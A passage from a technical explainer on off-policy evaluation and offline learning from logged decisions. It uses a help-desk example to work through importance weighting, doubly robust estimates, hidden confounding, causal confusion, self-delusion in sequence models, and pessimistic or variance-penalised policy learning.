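V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [ Σ π(a′ | x) q(x, a′) + w (r − q(x, a)) ]

Here a is the logged action, and a′ runs over all actions. With last year's model, the estimate for "always send B" starts at 0.60. The outcome is 0.4 above the prediction in each of the 140 solved cases and 0.6 below it in each of the 60 unsolved cases, so the errors add up to 56 − 36 = 20. Multiplying by the weight of 5 and dividing by 1,000 gives a correction of 0.10, which raises the estimate to 0.70.

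| Method | Estimate for "always send B" | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 0.70 | 0.055 |
| Self-normalised | 0.70 | 0.032 |
| Direct, with last year's model | 0.60 | 0 |
| Doubly robust, with last year's model | 0.70 | 0.033 |
| Live trial of 1,000 customers | 0.70 | 0.014 |

The doubly robust estimate is more precise than the inverse-propensity one because it multiplies the large weights by prediction errors, which are typically smaller than the rewards. Even a perfect model would reduce the standard error only to 0.032, because there are only 200 results for B.

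The estimator has this name because it is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are correct. The table below shows the average estimate when B's recorded propensity is 0.25 instead of the true 0.2, when the model predicts 0.60 instead of 0.70, and when both are wrong.

| | Direct | Inverse propensity | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wrong model | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
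| Wrong propensity | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Both wrong | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average of Δ × δ, where Δ is the model's error and δ is 1 minus the ratio of the true propensity to the recorded one. In the last row of the table, Δ is −0.10 and δ is 1 − 0.2/0.25 = 0.2, so the bias is −0.02. The bias is very small when both errors are small, but δ can be large. If the recorded propensity were 0.05, δ would be −3 and the doubly robust estimate would be 1.00, which is further from the truth than the model's uncorrected estimate. Whenever the recorded propensity is less than half the true one, the correction increases the model's error.

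These results assume that the analyst fitted the model on data not used to evaluate the policy, because a model's errors will be misleadingly small on the rows it was fitted to. According to Agarwal and Kakade, the usual solution is to split the log in half, use the model fitted on each half to evaluate the policy on the other, and average the two results. Statisticians call this *cross-fitting*.

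### Comparing two policies

The desk may care more about whether a new policy beats the current one than about the new policy's value. Jeunen and Ustimenko show that the difference between two policies' values can be easier to estimate than either value. When the current policy is also the logging policy, the inverse-propensity estimate of the difference is the average of (w − 1) r.

Suppose the desk considers sending B to 25% of customers instead of 20%, which would raise its success rate from 54% to 55%. The estimated value of the new policy has a standard error of 0.016, so an improvement of 0.01 would be hard to distinguish from noise. The estimated difference between the two policies has a standard error of only 0.003. If the log happens to contain unusually easy problems, both estimates are too high, and most of this error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The reduction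 is smaller for a policy that differs more from the current one. For "always send B", the standard error falls only from 0.055 to 0.051.

### Checking estimates against reality

An analyst can test these methods only when the right answer is known from another source. One option is to hide most of the labels in a labelled dataset. Dudík and colleagues took nine public classification datasets, guessed a class at random for each example, and kept only whether the guess was right. They estimated a trained classifier's error rate from these partial records and compared it with the true error rate, repeating this 500 times for each dataset. The direct method had a much larger bias than the others because its linear model did not fit the data well. The doubly robust estimates varied less than the inverse-propensity ones. But the conditions were easy for importance weighting, because the propensities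 were known exactly and were all equal, and no dataset had more than 26 classes.

#### Two logs from one experiment

*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Aihara and colleagues, 2021) provides a more realistic test. In November 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN ran a seven-day experiment that randomly selected one of two policies to choose the items each visitor saw. One policy picked items uniformly at random. The other used Thompson sampling, an algorithm that favours items likely to get clicks but still tries others. Each policy produced its own log, so the researchers could use one log to predict the other policy's click rate and then check the prediction against the actual rate in the other log.

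In the campaign covering all item types, visitors clicked on 0.50% of the Thompson sampling policy's recommendations and 0.35% of the random policy's. The next table shows the root mean squared error, in percentage points, when predicting the random policy's click rate from the Thompson sampling log.

| Method | 10,000 rows | 300,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | 0.190 | 0.049 |
| Self-normalised | 0.164 | 0.051 |
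| Direct | 0.080 | 0.103 |
| Doubly robust | 0.120 | 0.048 |
| Doubly robust with shrunken weights | 0.077 | 0.032 |

With 300,000 rows, the best method was typically off by about 9% of the true click rate, which is accurate enough to tell the two policies apart. With 10,000 rows, the inverse-propensity estimate was less accurate than assuming that both policies had the same click rate, which would have been off by only 0.15 points. Clicks are so rare that 10,000 rows contain only about 50 of them.

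The direct method did comparatively well on the small log, but thirty times as much data did not make it more accurate, as we would expect if most of its error is bias. In separate campaigns for men's and women's items, however, its error fell with more data. In both campaigns, it was the most accurate method with 10,000 rows, and the doubly robust method with shrunken weights was the most accurate with 300,000. Even the best method can be inaccurate on a small log. For men's items, the direct method's typical error with 10,000 rows was 0.30 percentage points, compared with a true click rate of 0.51%.

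Kato and colleagues object to an earlier version of this test. Thompson sampling normally learns from the clicks on its own recommendations, and another policy's log cannot reproduce that history. Treating a learning algorithm as a fixed policy may therefore bias the comparison. The objection applies most strongly when researchers try to predict the Thompson sampling policy's click rate, but the errors in the table are for the random policy, which doesn't learn. The test is also limited because the dataset contains only two policies, and Saito and colleagues assume that clicks on an item don't depend on the items displayed next to it.

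#### When the weights become enormous

*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) presents a log of 103 million advertisements from the company Criteo. Each advertisement has one to six slots for products, and the logging policy filled them at random, giving some products a higher chance than others. The propensity of a whole advertisement is the product of the probabilities for each slot, so it shrinks rapidly as slots are added. The average of 1/propensity is 12 for advertisements with one slot and 3.5 billion for those with six.

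The log contains no live trial of another policy, so the researchers instead checked the average weight, which should be 1. For a policy that picks products uniformly at random, the average was 0.98 with one slot but 0.37 with five, even though the five-slot data represented about 26 million advertisements. The 99% confidence interval for the five-slot average ran from about 0.26 to 0.49.

A smaller example shows why the average weight tends to be too low. Suppose the help-desk agents sent B in one case out of 10,000. About 90% of logs with 1,000 rows would contain no B, and the average weight for "always send B" would be 0 in those logs. In the other 10%, it would be at least 10. The average over all possible logs is still 1, but an analyst with one log will probably see 0. The confidence interval also fails, because its width depends on the weights that happened to appear in the log.

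The click-rate estimates for the five-slot advertisements were no better. The logging policy's own click rate was 1.26%. For the random policy, the inverse-propensity estimate was 0.59% and the self-normalised estimate was 1.57%. Choosing at random would therefore roughly halve clicks according to the first estimate and increase them by about a quarter according to the second. Lefortier and colleagues warn that self-normalising can "fail catastrophically" under these conditions, and they restricted their later experiments to advertisements with one slot.

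#### Sequences of decisions

Weights also multiply over a sequence of decisions. Suppose a help-desk conversation has ten replies and we want to know what would happen if all ten were of type B. If the agents choose each reply independently, about one in ten million conversations will contain only type B replies, and its weight will be about ten million.

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) compares 33 methods on sequences of decisions in eight simulated environments, including the Atari driving game Enduro. Because the environments were simulated, the researchers could find each policy's true value by running it 10,000 times. No method was consistently best. The most successful one, which combines importance weights with *fitted Q evaluation*, was within 10% of the best result in only 30% of the tests. Fitted Q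 evaluation is a direct method that learns to predict the total future reward from each context.

Some results go against common advice. Doubly robust methods sometimes did worse than the direct methods inside them, especially when the environment was random, the log was small, or the researchers had to estimate the propensities. Self-normalised weighting was usually more accurate than the unbiased version. Task length also mattered less than many researchers assume. Compared with a short task and two similar policies, a longer task made the estimates about ten times worse, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them about a hundred times worse. In Enduro, where each run lasted 1,000 steps, no direct method convincingly beat taking the average reward in the log.

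Voloshin and colleagues offer a decision tree for choosing a method, but they acknowledge that its questions are often hard to answer. An analyst may not know how badly a model fits or whether the log is large enough, and has no true value to tune against. In many real logs, the analyst also cannot verify overlap.

### Choosing the logging policy

Improving the log is often easier than improving the estimator. If the desk already plans to evaluate "always send B", Agarwal and Kakade suggest following that policy for a random half of customers. The propensity of B would then be 0.6, and the standard error of the inverse-propensity estimate would fall from 0.055 to 0.026. The desk would also solve 62% of problems instead of 54% while collecting the data.

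Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out the best logging policy for the inverse-propensity estimator when rewards are 0 or 1. If the designer knows nothing about the rewards or the policies that people will later want to evaluate, choosing uniformly at random gives the smallest worst-case error. If the designer knows both, the best logging policy that preserves overlap takes each action with a probability proportional to:

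π(a | x) × √r̄(x, a)

Actions that succeed more often need more rows because all the noise from large weights comes from successes. A failure adds 0 to the estimate whatever its weight. For a policy that always takes the same action in the same context, such as "always send B", following the formula means running that policy, and no other log can give a better estimate than this live trial.

A well-designed log can evaluate a randomised policy more precisely than a live trial of the same size. In one example, one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the policy under evaluation takes the worse action in 90% of cases. The best logging policy takes the better action 25% of the time instead of 10%, which reduces the variance by about a quarter compared with a live trial and earns more reward during logging. The benefit is much smaller when success rates are similar. To evaluate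 an even split between A and B, the desk should send B to 54% of customers, but this would reduce the standard error by only about 1% relative to a live trial.

A company usually wants to evaluate several policies from one log. Douglas and colleagues show that the designer should then replace π(a | x) in the formula with the square root of the average of π(a | x)² over the candidate policies. If the desk is equally interested in "always send A" and "always send B", it should again send B to 54% of customers. The standard errors would be 0.029 for A and 0.028 for B, compared with 0.019 and 0.055 from the agents' log.

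The designer rarely knows the true success rates in advance, and using noisy predictions instead can make the log less informative than a live trial. Douglas and colleagues recommend moving each prediction towards the average for its context, and moving it further when the predictions are less reliable. In their simulations, this usually made the designed log at least as informative as a live trial.

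A good log helps most when there are many possible actions. Another simulation had 10,000 possible recommendations, and the policy under evaluation chose among the ten best with equal probability. A log of 1,000 rows that covered only the ten recommendations with the highest predicted success was as useful as 100,000 rows of uniformly random choices. This comparison favours the smaller log, because its logging policy was already close to the one under evaluation.

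The designer of a narrow log of this kind can also break overlap on purpose, by leaving out some actions that the evaluated policy uses. Douglas and colleagues simulated a problem with 100,000 actions and a log of 1,000 rows. The policy under evaluation used 200 actions, but the best of the simple logging policies they tried covered 181. Leaving out a few actions introduced a small bias but avoided a larger amount of noise. However, the log contains no information about the missing actions, which is a problem for anyone who later wants to evaluate a policy that relies on them.

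## When the log omits the reasons for a choice

The estimates so far have assumed that help-desk agents choose replies at random. Real agents choose for reasons that the log often omits. For example, an agent might send the longer guide after seeing in a customer's account that the same printer has already failed twice this month. The difficulty of the problem is then a *confounder*, something that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If the log records difficulty, an analyst can compare easy cases with easy cases and hard with hard. Otherwise, difficulty is a *hidden confounder*, and the better reply can look worse in the log.

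### How the better reply comes out behind

Suppose half of 1,000 cases are easy and half are hard, and the agents can tell which is which. They mostly send the short fix (A) to the easy cases and the step-by-step guide (B) to the hard ones.

| Difficulty | Reply | Cases | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| Easy | B | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Hard | A | 100 | 30 | 30% |
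| Hard | B | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| All | A | 550 | 390 | 71% |
| All | B | 450 | 245 | 54% |

Reply B does better on both easy and hard cases. But without the difficulty column, only the last two rows are visible, and A appears better, at 71% to 54%, because it went mostly to easy cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Sending A to every customer would solve 55% of problems, compared with 70% for B.

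| Policy | Estimate from the log | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| A for a random 55%, B for the rest (the clone) | 0.635 | 0.62 |
| The agents | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| Always B | 0.54 | 0.70 |

A learner that relies on the logged outcomes will always send A and will solve fewer problems than the agents did. A clone without access to the difficulty sends A and B in the right proportions but to the wrong customers, which lowers the share of problems it solves by less than two percentage points. Learning from outcomes can therefore do worse than copying the agents, even when all the feedback is accurate.

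Better estimators don't help. If we estimate the propensities from this log, we get 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, and the inverse-propensity estimate for "always send A" is again 0.71. The doubly robust estimate is no better, because its model and its propensities both come from the same misleading rows. More data would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) makes the same point about sequences of decisions, where standard methods may miss the best policy even with powerful models and a log that covers the actions well.

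We also can't detect the problem from the log, because the log would look the same if the agents had chosen at random and A really were the better reply. For this reason, Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, call the assumption of no hidden confounding "fundamentally unverifiable".

In one medical example, the error had serious consequences. Observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women against coronary heart disease, and one large study found 40–50% fewer cases among women who took it. In a parallel randomised trial, the treated group had so many more cases that the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. One common explanation is confounding, since women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise more and eat better. Confounding can also make a good treatment look bad if doctors reserve it for the sickest patients.

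Developers of language models can make the same mistake. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe a system that sends harder queries to a larger model, so the larger model may appear to give worse answers in the log. They write that it is an open question whether the prompt and the rest of the logged context are enough to correct for this.

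### Causal confusion

A clone can also fail because its log contains too much information, as de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Suppose a network learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light, even though it is braking that turns on the light.

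For example, if the driver brakes for 20 frames in a drive of 1,000, the rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it matches the driver on 99.8% of frames. But when the network drives by this rule, the light starts off, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on. De Haan and colleagues call this *causal confusion*, or causal misidentification.

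De Haan and colleagues tested how common the problem is by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the inputs in several simulated tasks and games. Clones with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as clones without it, or never matched them. In the video game Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored fewer points. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment in which a clone given the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one without it, but covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4.

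Their solution is to train one network that works with any subset of its inputs switched off, then find which subset leads to good behaviour. To do this, they either ask the demonstrator about situations where the subsets lead to different actions, or try the subsets out and measure the reward. The first method needed far fewer questions than DAgger, but neither works with only an old log.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) offers a method that works from a fixed log, but only for cases where the clone repeats the previous action. It relies on knowing in advance which input is misleading. Researchers still disagree about whether causal confusion is a separate problem or a form of the compounding error described earlier. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews this dispute and concludes that, apart from questioning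 the demonstrator, which is resource-intensive, each type of case has needed its own fix. None of those fixes has yet been shown to work on another type.

### When a model's own actions mislead it

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, identify a different problem, which they call *self-delusion*. It affects sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models are one example. Suppose we train such a model on help-desk conversations that contain the replies and their results, but not the difficulty of the problem. The argument then runs as follows:

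1. The agents know the difficulty, and their replies depend on it.
2. An agent's reply is therefore evidence about the difficulty. When an agent sends A, the probability that the case is easy rises from 50% to 82% (450 of 550).
3. A model that predicts these conversations accurately has to make use of that evidence.
4. When the model chooses the reply itself, it does so without knowing the difficulty. Its choice of A is no evidence at all, and the probability of an easy case stays at 50%.
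5. The conversation so far looks the same whoever wrote the reply, so the model's next prediction still reflects the 82%.

The model therefore predicts a 71% success rate when it chooses A itself, but the true rate is 55%. Both figures match the earlier table because the error is the same one a person makes when reading the log without the difficulty column.

The error also affects what the model does next. Suppose A fails and the model has to reply again, and the agents' choices at each step depend only on difficulty. If an agent had sent the failed reply, the probability that the case is easy would be 56%. Since the model sent it, the correct probability is 22%. A model that wrongly uses 56% sends A again 59% of the time, up from 55% before A failed. If it used 22%, it would send A again 36% of the time.

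The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, which the notation do(a) represents. With θ for the hidden information, a for the action and o for the result, the two calculations are (∝ means "is proportional to"):

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening drops the middle term, so the model learns from the result of its action but not from the fact that it took it.

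#### Evidence from simulations

Ortega and colleagues compared the two calculations on a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time. The imitator that conditioned on its own actions settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs of 20 pulls. The imitator that treated its actions as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best lever in all three.

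Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar task for 2,000 steps, 100 times per setting, in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In some settings, the ordinary clone picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, however often it failed. *On-policy training*, which uses actions the learner itself produced, matched the demonstrator whenever the results gave any information about the right lever. Clones succeeded in more settings when the demonstrator was less accurate, because the demonstrator's actions then revealed less about what the demonstrator knew.

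#### Training a model to avoid the mistake

To teach a model the second calculation, Ortega and colleagues let it act and then ask a demonstrator who knows θ what they would have done. This closely resembles DAgger, but it is meant to correct self-delusion, which remains however much data the model has. DAgger corrects copying errors, so it becomes less useful as the clone gets closer to an exact copy.

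A fixed log is not enough in general. If the model sends B where the agent sent A, the rest of the logged conversation no longer applies. We can't switch to another conversation that begins with B, because that customer's problem may be easier or harder. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) gets round this by inferring the hidden information from how the environment responds rather than from the demonstrator's actions. The method assumes that whatever explains the environment's responses also explains the demonstrator's choices. Swamy and colleagues are sceptical of methods that use only a log, and argue that preventing the problem requires interaction with the environment.

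#### How much it matters for language models

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that has to name the author of a research paper without the information to identify them. The model guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author usually know who it is, so the model may continue the text as if its guess were a fact.

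Their experiment used a much simpler task, a padlock with 15 switches. A small model learned from demonstrators who knew the code, but the code for five of the switches changed in each game. After flipping those switches, the model was far too confident that the lock would open. Further training on its own attempts corrected this overconfidence, reducing the measured error in its predictions from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16% to 17% because the training could not supply the missing code.

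Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the observations already reveal most of what the demonstrator knew. If customers' messages make the difficulty obvious, an agent's choice of reply adds no information about it. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) shows that models trained only on recorded data can still learn strategies for running experiments and use them once they are able to act. However, the paper describes confounding as a challenge for such models.

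### Randomising some decisions

The most reliable way to remove hidden confounding is to make some choices at random. Suppose the desk's software picks the reply by coin flip for 1,000 customers. On average, A would solve 55% of its cases and B 70%. The standard error of this 15-point difference would be about 3 points, which is small enough to show that B is better. During the test, the desk would solve 62.5% of problems instead of the 63.5% it solves when agents choose the replies, or about ten fewer. With only 100 customers, the standard error would be nearly 10 points, and the test could easily be inconclusive.

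Randomising is harder to justify when a wrong choice could injure someone. Something other than the action may also need to be randomised. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) considers people who rate a language model's answers to their own questions. Medical experts tend to ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A model trained on these ratings could wrongly learn that other people like jargon too. Assigning questions at random would remove the link between who is rating and what they rate.

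### Recording the reasons

If the desk had logged the difficulty, the existing 1,000 rows would be enough. The propensity of A is 0.9 for easy cases and 0.2 for hard ones, so the inverse-propensity estimate for "always send A" is (360/0.9 + 30/0.2) / 1,000 = 0.55. The same calculation for B gives (45/0.1 + 200/0.8) / 1,000 = 0.70.

In practice, people choose for many reasons. Liao, Ren and Yang note in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) that recording every relevant variable can be expensive or impossible. Recording more reasons can also reveal a lack of overlap. If the agents had sent B to every hard case, the difficulty column would show that the log has no information about A on hard cases.

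Some extra columns make the imitator worse, as the brake light did. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) simulates a four-legged robot in a maze. The demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass readings predict the demonstrator's turns in the log, but that relationship changes when the wind does. Imitators that used every input almost never reached the goal. The paper's new methods leave out the compass. Averaged over several tasks, they reached about 90% of the demonstrator's success rate.

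These methods need a diagram of what causes what to decide which inputs to leave out, and they also need to practise in the environment. Leaving out the compass was not enough for ordinary cloning, whose success relative to the demonstrator fell from 89% in a medium maze to 71% in a large one. The researchers attribute this drop to compounding error.

#### Noisy measurements of the reason

Sometimes the log contains a proxy variable, a rough indicator of the confounder. Suppose that 80% of hard cases and 20% of easy ones come with a long message, and that message length is otherwise unrelated to the reply or the result. If we treat length as though it were difficulty, the estimates become 0.67 for A and 0.57 for B. This is an improvement, but A still looks better.

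We can do better if we know how accurate the measurement is. Suppose message length is right 80% of the time. Of the 390 problems that A solved, 294 came with short messages. If e of the 390 were easy, then 0.8e + 0.2(390 − e) = 294, so e = 360, which is correct. Repeating this for the other totals recovers the whole table. But an analyst who thought that message length was right 90% of the time would get 0.64 for A and 0.60 for B, and would choose the wrong reply.

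In *Policy Evaluation with Latent Confounders via Optimal Balance*, Bennett and Kallus (2019) develop a general method of this type. They prove that no single set of importance weights can be unbiased for every relationship between the confounder and the outcome, so they look for weights that work acceptably across a class of relationships. Their method depends on already having a correct model of how the measurements relate to the confounder.

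#### Instruments

An *instrument* is something that influences the choice of action but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. If a rota assigns customers to agents, and some agents send the guide more often than others, the rota could be an instrument. It would not be one if those agents were also better at answering follow-up questions.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses the earlier part of a log as an instrument. In its example, airline staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasonal events that the log omits. The recorded prices also reflect changes in operating costs that the staff didn't know about. A simple clone learns to imitate the cost changes as if the staff had chosen them. The method avoids this by using only history old enough to be unrelated to today's cost changes.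 The analyst must know how old that is, and older history is less helpful for predicting the present. The method also assumes that the unknown costs are added to the price the staff intended.

Liao and colleagues combine instruments and noisy measurements from several logs when no single log is sufficient. They then choose the policy with the best pessimistic estimate, to allow for the remaining statistical uncertainty. Their guarantees hold only if the analyst is right about which variables affect which.

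### Putting bounds on the harm

Without any of this extra information, we can ask how strong hidden confounding would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Kallus and Zhou use a number, Γ (gamma), to limit how far hidden reasons can change the odds of each choice. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the help-desk log, the odds of A are about 1.2 to 1. If Γ is 2, the odds for a particular customer could be anywhere from half to twice that, which means a propensity for A between 38% and 71%.

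If W is 1 divided by the propensity estimated from the log, the correct value for each row must lie between these limits:

1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1)

To find the lowest possible success rate for a reply, we give its successes the smallest weight and its failures the largest, and then take the self-normalised average. Reversing the weights gives the highest. These are the ranges for the help desk, ignoring sampling error:

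| Γ | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 1.2 | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.49 to 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.57 to 0.82 | 0.36 to 0.72 |
| 7.4 | 0.28 to 0.94 | 0.12 to 0.91 |

The last row uses the true amount of confounding, because the agents' odds of sending A to an easy case are 9 to 1, which is 7.4 times the odds in the log. The agents' success rate of 63.5% needs no correction, because the log records it directly. "Always send A" is certain to beat that rate only if Γ is below about 1.45. A manager who thought Γ might be 2 would let the agents keep choosing, which would avoid the drop to 55% but miss the chance of reaching 70%.

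Kallus and Zhou use this idea to search for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current medical practice. They prove that if Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding, the chosen policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the log grows.

They tested the method on the hormone therapy data, learning policies from 48,458 records in the observational study and evaluating them on 13,594 from the randomised trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial benefit from treatment, whose size they varied. When the benefit was moderate, standard methods did worse than treating nobody, while the cautious method did better for some values of Γ. When the benefit was large, the cautious method was at a disadvantage because it treated too few women.

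Γ is hard to choose. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn to see how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone therapy data, most variables other than age changed the odds by a factor of no more than about 1.2. An analyst who doubts that any missing variable matters as much as age could use that as a guide. But the analyst would still be judging something the log doesn't contain, and at the help desk the missing variable changes the odds far more.

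More recent work has made the calculations more precise. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) reports that its method learned better policies than Kallus and Zhou's in simulations with strong confounding, but the method still needs a value for Γ. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting an evaluation with a wide range until someone collects data that resolves the confounding.

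## When learning from outcomes beats copying

A learner that uses logged outcomes to choose a policy has to compare many estimates, and some will be too high by chance. A clone avoids this risk because it ignores the outcomes, and it performs about as well as the people it copies. Learning from outcomes can do better, but only if lucky results don't mislead the learner. To keep this problem separate from hidden confounding, suppose again that the help-desk agents choose replies at random and that the feedback is accurate.

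### Why the highest estimate is misleading

Suppose that, beyond the original 1,000 cases, the agents try 20 experimental replies five times each, and that each reply has a true success rate of 50%. Any one reply has a 19% chance of solving at least four of its five cases, but there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. That reply's recorded success rate will be at least 80%, compared with 70% for the step-by-step guide (B). A learner that picks the reply with the highest recorded rate will therefore almost certainly replace B with one that is no better than the short fix (A).

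Each reply's success rate is an unbiased estimate, but the highest one is probably inflated by luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

The problem gets worse if the learner can choose a different reply for every question. Suppose each of the original 1,000 questions appears in the log once. One possible policy sends the logged reply wherever it worked and the other reply wherever it failed. Its inverse-propensity estimate is (400/0.8 + 140/0.2) / 1,000 = 1.20, an impossible success rate of 120%. This policy has only memorised which logged replies worked, and on new questions it might do no better than A.

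### Pessimism

One remedy is to rank the options by a lower bound on their value, which researchers call *pessimism*. Kallus and Zhou's method is pessimistic about hidden reasons for a choice, but a learner can be pessimistic about luck in the same way. For the help desk, we can subtract a margin from each success rate, large enough that all 22 lower bounds hold at once with 95% probability:

| Reply | Cases | Success rate | Margin | Lower bound |
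|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short fix | 800 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| B, step-by-step guide | 200 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| An experimental reply that solved all five cases | 5 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

(The margin is √(log(22/0.05)/2n), where n is the number of cases. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray.)

The learner now picks B. Pessimism protects the desk from bad choices, but it would also make the learner reject an experimental reply that really did solve every problem, because five cases are too few to show this.

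### Penalising variance

Swaminathan and Joachims apply the same idea to importance weighting. They penalise policies with noisy estimates, such as those that favour rarely logged actions. Their principle, *counterfactual risk minimisation*, is to choose the policy that maximises:

V̂(π) − λ √(Var(π)/n)

V̂(π) is the inverse-propensity estimate with clipped weights, Var(π) is the sample variance of the weighted rewards, and n is the number of rows. The square root is the standard error of the estimate, and λ sets how heavily it is penalized. On the original help-desk log, the best policy is still "always send B" for any λ up to about 3.3. With a λ of 5, the best policy sends B to 37% of customers, and with a very large λ, to 18%. A heavier penalty brings the policy closer to the agents' own rate of 20%.

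Swaminathan and Joachims derive the penalty from a lower bound on the policy's value, but the bound is too loose to use here. At 95% confidence, it subtracts at least 0.93 from the estimate of 0.70 for "always send B", so the bound is negative. In practice, developers choose λ by testing on held-out rows. The bound is more useful for showing what the error depends on. For example, *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) points out that when the variance is small enough, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

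The bound also depends on how flexible the policy class is. This matters for the memorising policy, whose standard error of 0.052 is slightly lower than the 0.055 for "always send B". "Always send B" would not rank above it at any value of λ, so the developer has to rule out the memorising policy by restricting the policy class.

The scale of the rewards also matters. With rewards of 1 and 0, an action missing from the log counts as a failure. If we instead scored a solved problem as 0 and an unsolved one as −1, a policy that always chose a missing action, such as telephoning every customer, would get 0, the best possible score, with no variance. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rescale rewards so that the worst outcome is 0.

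The POEM algorithm was tested on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. A weak logging policy guessed the labels, and the feedback was only the number of wrong ones. On a dataset with 22 possible labels, the logging policy got 3.45 wrong per item. Maximising the clipped estimate alone reduced this to 2.81, and adding the variance penalty reduced it to 2.20. The penalty gave a statistically significant improvement on all four datasets, although on one of them the number of wrong labels fell only from 0.921 to 0.918. When the logging policy almost always gave the same answer to the same item, POEM did no better than repeating that answer, which is a sensible fallback for a log with so little variety.

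### Copying as the safe default

*Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019) uses copying itself as the penalty. An importance weight w is never less than 1 + log w, so putting 1 + log w in its place gives a cautious version of the inverse-propensity estimate. The method then adds a term for imitation, with strength ε. In its simplest form, the learner maximises this sum over the rows of the log:

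Σ (r + ε) log π(a | x)

This is behaviour cloning with unequal weights. Each row has a weight of ε, plus 1 if the case was solved. If ε is very large, the result is the ordinary clone, which sends B to 20% of customers. With an ε of 1, the share rises to 22%. With an ε of 0, the learner clones only the 540 solved cases, 140 of which used B, so it sends B to 26%.

Copying can replace the variance penalty because the importance weights all equal 1 when the new policy matches the logging policy, and vary more as the two policies diverge. For small changes, the variance of the weights is about twice the KL divergence that cloning minimises. The learner also doesn't need the propensities, which real logs often lack because of engineering complications.

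This safety keeps the improvement small. Even with an ε of 0, the policy solves only 55.2% of problems, compared with 54% for the agents and 70% for always sending B.

For continuous actions, a popular method called TD3+BC makes the trade-off explicit. As *Expert or not?* (2025) explains, it maximises the average over the log of:

λ Q(x, π(x)) − (π(x) − a)²

Q is the estimated total reward, and the second term penalises distance from the logged action. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested penalties of this type on a problem where the best action is the point (0, 0) but the logged actions cluster around (2, 2). With 10,000 rows, the learned policies settled between the two. This happens because the reward falls with the squared distance from the best action, which puts the optimum for each coordinate at 2/(1 + λ). With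 a λ of 1, the policy would stop at (1, 1) however long the log was, so a penalty that stays fixed as the log grows preserves some of the demonstrators' errors.

### Rewards that arrive later

In a conversation with several replies, we may not know until the end whether an early reply was any good. *Offline reinforcement learning* learns from a fixed log of such sequences without any new trials. Many of its methods estimate Q(x, a), which here means the total reward from taking action a in context x and making the best choices afterwards. A pessimistic version repeats the following update until the values settle:

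Q(x, a) ← r̂(x, a) − b(x, a) + the average of the highest Q(x′, a′)

Here r̂(x, a) is the average logged reward, and x′ is the next context. For each x′, the learner takes the highest value over the possible actions a′, then averages these values over the contexts that followed in the log. The penalty b(x, a) is larger for actions that appear in fewer rows.

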